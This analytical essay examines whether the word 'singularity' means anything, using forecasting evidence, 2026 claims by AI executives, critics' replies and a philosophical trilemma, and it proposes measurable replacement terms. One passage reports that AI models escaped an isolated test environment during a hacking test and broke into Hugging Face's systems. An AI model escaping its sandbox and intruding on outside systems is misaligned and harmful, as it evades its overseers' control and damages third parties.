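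More knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee better foresight either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists about long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that they did about equally well overall. The questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the result is weak evidence about AI forecasts alone.

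Over longer periods, forecasters draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. At the time of the survey, AI met that standard on tasks of up to 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would require about 2.4 doublings. That would take less than a year if the length doubled every 131 days, the pace METR has measured since 2023 for its 50% horizon. All three groups apparently expected slower progress, at least on the harder 80% standard.

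These mistakes weaken Altman's suggestion that expectations simply rise along with capabilities, because people can get used to a system after it appears and still fail to predict the next one. They don't confirm Vinge's claim, since forecasters can make large mistakes even when no superhuman minds are involved. They also don't show that forecasting has failed, since someone who always guesses too low can correct for it.

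Change can also feel manageable without being safe. Zvi (2025), in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. Habituation could make this problem worse if people stop looking for dangers they would once have noticed.

Believing in a limit to prediction can also discourage people from thinking about the future. According to an essay from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, the mere prospect of a singularity leads people to treat events decades away as unknowable, so they value haste and give less attention to the distant future. Hanson similarly complained in 1998 that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point.

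### People who are not enhanced

The limit of prediction recedes only for those whose foresight grows. In the illustration, a person who stays at 40 units can see 10 years ahead at first, but only 2.5 years once the pace has quadrupled, even though their mind has not got worse. Kurzweil accepted that the change would still look like a rupture to such people. They would still face Vinge's wall, even if others could see past it.

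How much this limit matters to ordinary people depends on whether they can live apart from the change. In the 1998 exchange, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity and barely notice it. He thought the few who disappeared from view would still need everyone else for physical power and supplies. If so, ordinary people could keep some control over events they don't understand. Vinge disagreed because he thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure. Ordinary people might then have to live with the results of decisions they could neither predict nor influence.

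Unenhanced people could also rely on forecasts they couldn't make themselves. A chess fan who doesn't understand a position can ask a chess program who is winning, and she has good reason to trust the answer because programs have been right so often. A government could consult enhanced forecasters in the same way, judging them by their past predictions without following their reasoning. But building a record takes time, and if officials needed five years of results before they trusted a forecaster, and the pace of change quadrupled during those years, much of the record would date from when change was slower.

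## Is the word empty as people use it, and should it be dropped?

In 2026 several people who run AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was close. A claim that it has begun should be easier to check than a forecast, because nobody has to wait for a date, but listeners still need to know what to look for. They can apply the same four-part test: a quantity with a measure, a pattern of growth, a date or trigger, and an observation that would count against the claim.

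### The claims of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made the claim first. On a podcast in early January, he said that people had entered the singularity, which he called "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". According to LaPresse (2026), he meant an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. This gives a pattern and a date, but no measure of AI's intelligence and no way to tell if the point of no return were still ahead. Exponential growth can't show that, because its curve has the same shape at every date.

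Musk's later versions were weaker. Commenting at the end of January on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other, he saw "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). On 22 July he wrote "We are in the Singularity", and about a week later he added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. That last claim is true, but was already true when the best computer programs could only calculate and play board games. Musk didn't say how many things AI must be superhuman at for this to be the singularity.

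He has been more exact about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. In 2024 he predicted it by 2025, and when 2025 ended without it he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). People could see that the 2025 forecast had failed, but it's hard to see what would show his claims about the singularity to be wrong.

In January, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called Musk's claim "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of an interview with Bloomberg. He put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, using a demanding definition that requires a system to have every cognitive ability that people have. He said existing systems couldn't come up with good scientific questions, keep learning after training, or perform consistently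 across tasks. He also told Bloomberg that the singularity was "another way of expressing reaching full AGI", according to Digital Today. That meaning is fairly clear, although it describes a level of ability and not how fast anything grows.

In May Hassabis closed Google's developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later he told Semafor that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". These remarks conflict, because people who are already in the singularity can't also be in its foothills. The image works better with his earlier definition, which makes AGI the mountain. He thought AGI could be four years away or less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In June he changed the claim again. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as expecting people to realise in ten years that "we were standing in the foothills of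 the singularity now". Nobody can check that before 2036, and the answer will depend on what people mean by the word then.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the most widely reported claim on a podcast released on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, and "This is the moment." Neither remark defines the singularity, so journalists supplied definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, unleashing rapid progress that may be hard to control. The Week describes a point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. A system that improves itself at a pace people can follow could meet the first description but not the second.

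Altman was more careful in his 2025 essay. As Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*, he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. The essay also presented the change as gradual, which creates another problem. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes that if the transformation can begin while daily life seems normal, people could treat each new AI capability as another sign that it has arrived. Both uneventful periods and dramatic advances would then count in favour of the claim.

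The most careful claim came from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in a lecture at the IMF's October meeting in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes the singularity as a time when AI systems "drastically increase the pace of overall scientific and technical progress", so that people struggle to keep up. Clark said the evidence of 2026 had convinced him that the singularity had begun. AI systems had contributed core insights to solutions of old mathematical problems, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI could increasingly operate laboratory equipment. He expected all of science to speed up in the coming years.

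This forecast could fail, but the evidence bears on it only indirectly. An AI system may help solve a famous problem while science as a whole keeps moving at its old pace. Clark himself says that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. That trend suggests a test. If the number of similarly important discoveries per researcher is still falling five years from now in fields that use AI heavily, his forecast will look wrong. Somebody would have to decide which discoveries are similarly important, but drug researchers already count approvals per billion dollars.

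| Speaker | Sense of the word | What the claim supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January | Irreversible acceleration past human intelligence | An exponential pattern; a date (now) | A measure; an observation that would refute it |
| Musk, late July | AI better than people at many things | A date (now) | How many things; a pattern; a refuting observation |
| Hassabis, early 2026 | Another name for full AGI | Abilities still missing; even odds by 2030 | A pattern of growth |
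| Hassabis, May | The present era | A date (now) | The other three parts |
| Altman, July | None stated | A date (now) | The other three parts |
| Clark, October | AI greatly speeding up science and technology | A pattern (faster); a rough date (the coming years) | A measure |

### How the critics used the word

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that as far as he knew none of the speakers had defined the word. His complaint fits Altman's podcast remark but is too strong for Musk, who had offered a loose definition, and for Hassabis, who had offered two.

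Marcus then tried several definitions himself. If the singularity means technology growing beyond human control, it hasn't come, because people can still switch the systems off. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI through brain implants, which hasn't happened either. In Vinge's sense, people lose the ability to see ahead, and Marcus doesn't think they have. If the word means Good's machine, which far surpasses people at everything intellectual, current AI is nowhere near it. By Marcus's count, it could do at most two of the ten tasks in a bet he had made eighteen months earlier.

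His subtitle claims that nobody knows what "singularity" means, but his argument that it hasn't happened works only because several of the word's meanings are clear enough to check. His own evidence suggests that the word has too many meanings, rather than none, and that speakers don't choose one.

Marcus also points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that AI has made human workers unnecessary, but weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, which could start inside one AI company while other companies kept hiring.

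Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. According to Shivam, Russell pointed to Altman's statement in June that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a good way to handle a vague claim, because Russell compared it with a dated, roughly measurable one by the same speaker. But the comparison assumes that Altman meant self-improvement by "singularity," and on the podcast he may have meant something looser.

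Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", The Week reports. Shivam notes that Huang had said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved. The two statements contradict each other if the singularity is just another name for AGI, as Hassabis told Bloomberg, but not on Good's or Vinge's definition, because a machine can match people without going on to design something far better.

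Other critics were really arguing about control. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer James Barrat took the break-in as support for Altman, saying AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, but these models had been pursuing a task people gave them.

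Jackson is probably right about the models, but this is one more definition, and neither Good nor Vinge required a machine to have goals of its own. Good's machine could design better machines because its owners asked it to. A system without its own goals might therefore take part in an intelligence explosion, and one that escaped and looked after itself might never become more intelligent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the simpler objection that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity," which applies to nearly all the claims of 2026.

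### A case for eliminating the concept

A 2023 article in *Philosophy and Technology* goes beyond these complaints. It poses a trilemma for people who believe that a technological singularity is likely soon and that society should act now to make it a good one. The author argues that when they use the word, they must mean it literally, metaphorically or not at all, and that each option creates problems for their position. The author concludes that researchers should stop looking for the right definition and give up the concept.

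In the literal sense, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. One of the trilemma's examples is water going down a drain. In a simple formula, the water's speed is a constant divided by its distance from the centre of the whirlpool, so the speed is infinite at the centre. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so the infinity is an artefact of the mathematics. The trilemma's author thinks a literal technological singularity would be one too.

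That is probably right about the infinity, but the formula can still be accurate farther from the centre. Suppose water 10 centimetres from the centre moves at 10 centimetres a second. The formula predicts a speed of 1 metre a second at a distance of 1 centimetre. It predicts the speed of light only at a distance smaller than a hydrogen atom, and in a real sink it fails long before that because of friction and the whirlpool's hollow core. Still, someone can measure whether the water speeds up tenfold on its way in without knowing what happens at the centre. Equations for the growth of AI can be useful in the same way before they stop applying.

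The trilemma's author considers a reply of this kind from Chalmers, who adds up an infinite series of ever faster machines, accepts that physics would interrupt it, and thinks the finite rise would still matter. The author objects that Chalmers must either keep the literal sense and accept that it is impossible, or fall back on a metaphor. But "machines will become a thousand times as fast as people within a few years" is a literal claim about a large finite number.

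The objection does apply to people who take the date from an equation and forget that the equation breaks down. Shivam quotes figures from Forbes showing that the gaps between Anthropic's main models shrank from 444 days to 186 and then 73. Each gap was about 0.4 times as long as the one before. If this had continued, infinitely many models would have appeared within the next seven weeks, but the gaps in 2026 have averaged roughly 60 days. The series is a good example of an extrapolation that predicts a literal singularity that doesn't happen. It was never a good measure of intelligence, since version numbers are partly a marketing decision, as Shivam notes.

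Most believers use the word more loosely, as a metaphor for a technological change that transforms human life before the middle of the century. They usually argue that technology has long been accelerating, that it will keep accelerating for several more decades, and that such progress would change everything. The trilemma's author replies that the same data fit an S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off. If so, the belief is underdetermined, because the evidence supports a rival belief equally well.

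For many trends this is true today, but it needn't stay true. An S-curve with a ceiling L grows at the rate

growth rate = k × (1 − y/L)

where y is the present level and k is the growth rate at the very beginning. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than the exponential would require, which nobody could detect. At 20% of the ceiling it is a fifth slower, and at half the ceiling it has fallen by half. Careful measurements could therefore separate the two curves well before growth stopped. Until then, the sensible response is to keep measuring. When the evidence in a burglary fits two suspects equally well, the detective can't charge the gardener yet, but everyone understands the claim that the gardener did it.

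Believers in the singularity may not need to show that growth will continue without limit, because growth that eventually levels off could still transform human life first. To rule out such a transformation, a critic would have to show that the limit is low.

The trilemma's author tries to strengthen the case by arguing that species grow along S-curves as they fill their niches, and that exempting technology from this natural law would be special pleading. Technology may well follow the law, but we can't infer from it how high the ceiling is. The law is also hard to test. When later data depart from an S-curve that had fit well, the author blames the fitting program, the forecaster's choices or the quality of the data, and keeps the law. Any of these may be at fault in a particular case, but if one of them can always be blamed, the law is about as hard to refute as the singularity is supposed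 to be.

A better argument in the same part of the trilemma concerns abilities that nobody has started to study. Suppose researchers know of ten processes that general intelligence needs, and AI scores 0.9 out of 1 on each. The total remaining distance is 1. If researchers then discover five more necessary processes on which AI scores zero, the distance rises to 6, even though no system has got worse. Progress on the known processes therefore can't show how many others remain undiscovered. This is a serious reason to doubt any claim that general intelligence is nearly here, including the one about foothills. But doubting whether the claim is true presupposes that it means something.

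The trilemma's author says that if the literal and metaphorical senses of "singularity" both fail, the word is nonsense, and claims that contain it are pseudoscience because they can't be shown to be false.

The word "singularity" would still have meaning even if its literal reading described something impossible and its metaphorical reading something doubtful. A claim can also be meaningful when it is impossible to refute. No finite search could refute the claim that there is life elsewhere in the universe, yet people understand it. The philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed refutability as a test, used it to separate science from other kinds of claim, and he didn't think that everything outside science was nonsense.

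The author also accepts that society can plan for advanced AI without talking about a singularity, and that machines could still reach superhuman intelligence. So dropping the word would not change that last forecast, which is the most important one.

These replies apply only to people who say what they mean by the word. On its own, "the singularity is here" makes no definite claim until the speaker adds one. The replies also don't excuse a speaker who uses several senses at once. A listener may take "a point of no return" to mean that control of the future has been lost, and later learn that the evidence was AI being very good at many things. Hutter's definitions of an explosion and a singularity are precise enough to avoid this, but nobody who spoke in 2026 had to use them.

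### Does Hanson's sense let the word mean anything?

In 2008 Robin Hanson proposed using the word much more broadly, for an overwhelming departure from earlier trends followed by uneven and dizzyingly fast change. His examples were the Big Bang, the appearance of brain-like structures, the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. He suggested that intelligent machines could bring the next one.

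The trilemma's author compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Humpty Dumpty explains his private meaning only after Alice says she doesn't understand him, while Hanson stated his definition openly. Scientists often redefine ordinary words like "force" and "work" without confusing anyone who has read the definition.

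Hanson's sense also excludes a lot. Steady exponential growth isn't a singularity, however long it continues, because it keeps to its earlier trend. Altman's "one smooth curve" wouldn't qualify. An economist could make the definition exact, and testable with ordinary statistics, by requiring, for instance, that the doubling time of world output fall at least tenfold within a generation. At 3% annual growth, output doubles about every 23 years, so a singularity would require it to double in about 2.3 years or less.

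Without a number like this, "overwhelming" can be applied very loosely. The Big Bang is an odd example anyway, since cosmologists know of no earlier trend that it departed from. The definition is also weak for this subject because it doesn't mention intelligence. If a new source of energy made the economy grow ten times as fast, Hanson's singularity would have arrived, though machines might be no smarter than before. His definition is best suited to comparing AI with farming and industry, and is a poor way to find out whether machines are designing better machines.

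### What could replace it

Several narrower terms already exist, and each of them gives up part of what people have wanted from "singularity".

| Replacement | What people could check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Whether machines quickly go far beyond people on an agreed set of tasks | The effects on society; the limit of prediction |
| Recursive self-improvement | How much AI research AI systems do, and whether each generation makes the next one easier | How fast it happens; how far it goes |
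| The AI exponential | Whether a doubling time stays constant | Any feedback; any special date |
| A stated growth threshold | Whether a named quantity grows at a named rate | The cause; whether the quantity matters |

"Intelligence explosion" is the replacement closest to what Good described. It rightly makes the claim about what machines can do, and a list of tasks like the one in Marcus's bet is enough for a rough test. If AI went from doing two of the ten tasks to doing all ten in a year, and then far outdid the best people on each, it would be hard to deny that something explosive had happened. The term still needs a definition of "rapid", since Loosemore allows a century for the rise and most other people have years or months in mind.

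Shivam prefers the term "recursive self-improvement" because people can check whether it is happening: "Either a system is doing this, or it isn't." In practice, the line is much less clear. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem from start to finish and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents did most of the research without setting its direction. Axios says the industry hasn't yet reached full recursive self-improvement, defined as AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. That definition leaves open how little guidance counts as "minimal". Under the broader use of the term, which allows any amount of human help, the process has clearly started.

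Treating the singularity as a matter of degree works better. A company could report the share of research decisions that people made for each new model, along with the staff time and computing power the model required. Outsiders could then track whether those figures rose or fell. The figures wouldn't measure how fast progress was, since even fully automated research can slow down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential", according to Axios. This at least commits him to a pattern of growth. If he also names a quantity, the claim fails when that quantity's doubling time lengthens or keeps shrinking. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect it to keep shrinking, so the phrase better suits someone who expects very fast growth at a steady rate.

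A stated growth threshold is the easiest to check. For example, a forecaster could say that an explosion is under way if METR's time horizon doubles every month for six months. Shivam gives figures of about four minutes in March 2024 and about twelve hours in early 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. The threshold would therefore require a clear break from the trend. Six doublings from twelve hours would give 768 hours, or about nineteen working weeks.

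The example also shows how such a threshold can fail. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so with its current tasks it couldn't have confirmed even the first of the six doublings. Companies could also train their models to do well on the tasks in the test, and the number would rise much faster than anything people care about. A forecaster can reduce both risks by naming two or three unrelated quantities and requiring all of them to speed up.

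None of these terms covers Vinge's idea that people lose the ability to see ahead. That idea needs its own name, such as "shrinking prediction horizon", and its own test, which is whether forecasters' scores fall over a fixed number of years. If people stopped using "singularity", they would probably take longest to find a new word for this idea, because most of the alternatives describe machines, while Vinge was partly describing forecasters.

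### When to drop it

One way to decide is to remove "singularity" from a claim and see what is left. Hassabis's claim becomes a forecast that AGI could arrive in about four years. That version is better because he can say what he means by AGI. Clark's claim becomes a forecast that AI will speed up science. Musk's late-July claim becomes only that AI is superhuman at many things. Altman's claim has nothing left except his excitement.

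People who make forecasts, or say that one has come true, should drop the word or define it where they use it. The stronger proposal, to drop the concept everywhere, has drawbacks that the trilemma's author doesn't consider. People have argued about the singularity using that word for sixty years, and readers who don't know its different senses will misread Vinge and Kurzweil. Mathematicians and physicists also need the word in its original sense. A growth model that reaches infinity on a certain date has a singularity on that date, and there is no better name for it.

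People can already discuss the practical problem without using the word "singularity" or settling what it means. In July more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways of slowing down frontier AI development. Shivam describes the condition they had in mind as automated AI research compounding faster than institutions can track. To support or oppose that request, people have to settle how fast institutions can track AI research. For that, a government would need to choose a quantity, measure it regularly, and say in advance what rate would be too fast.
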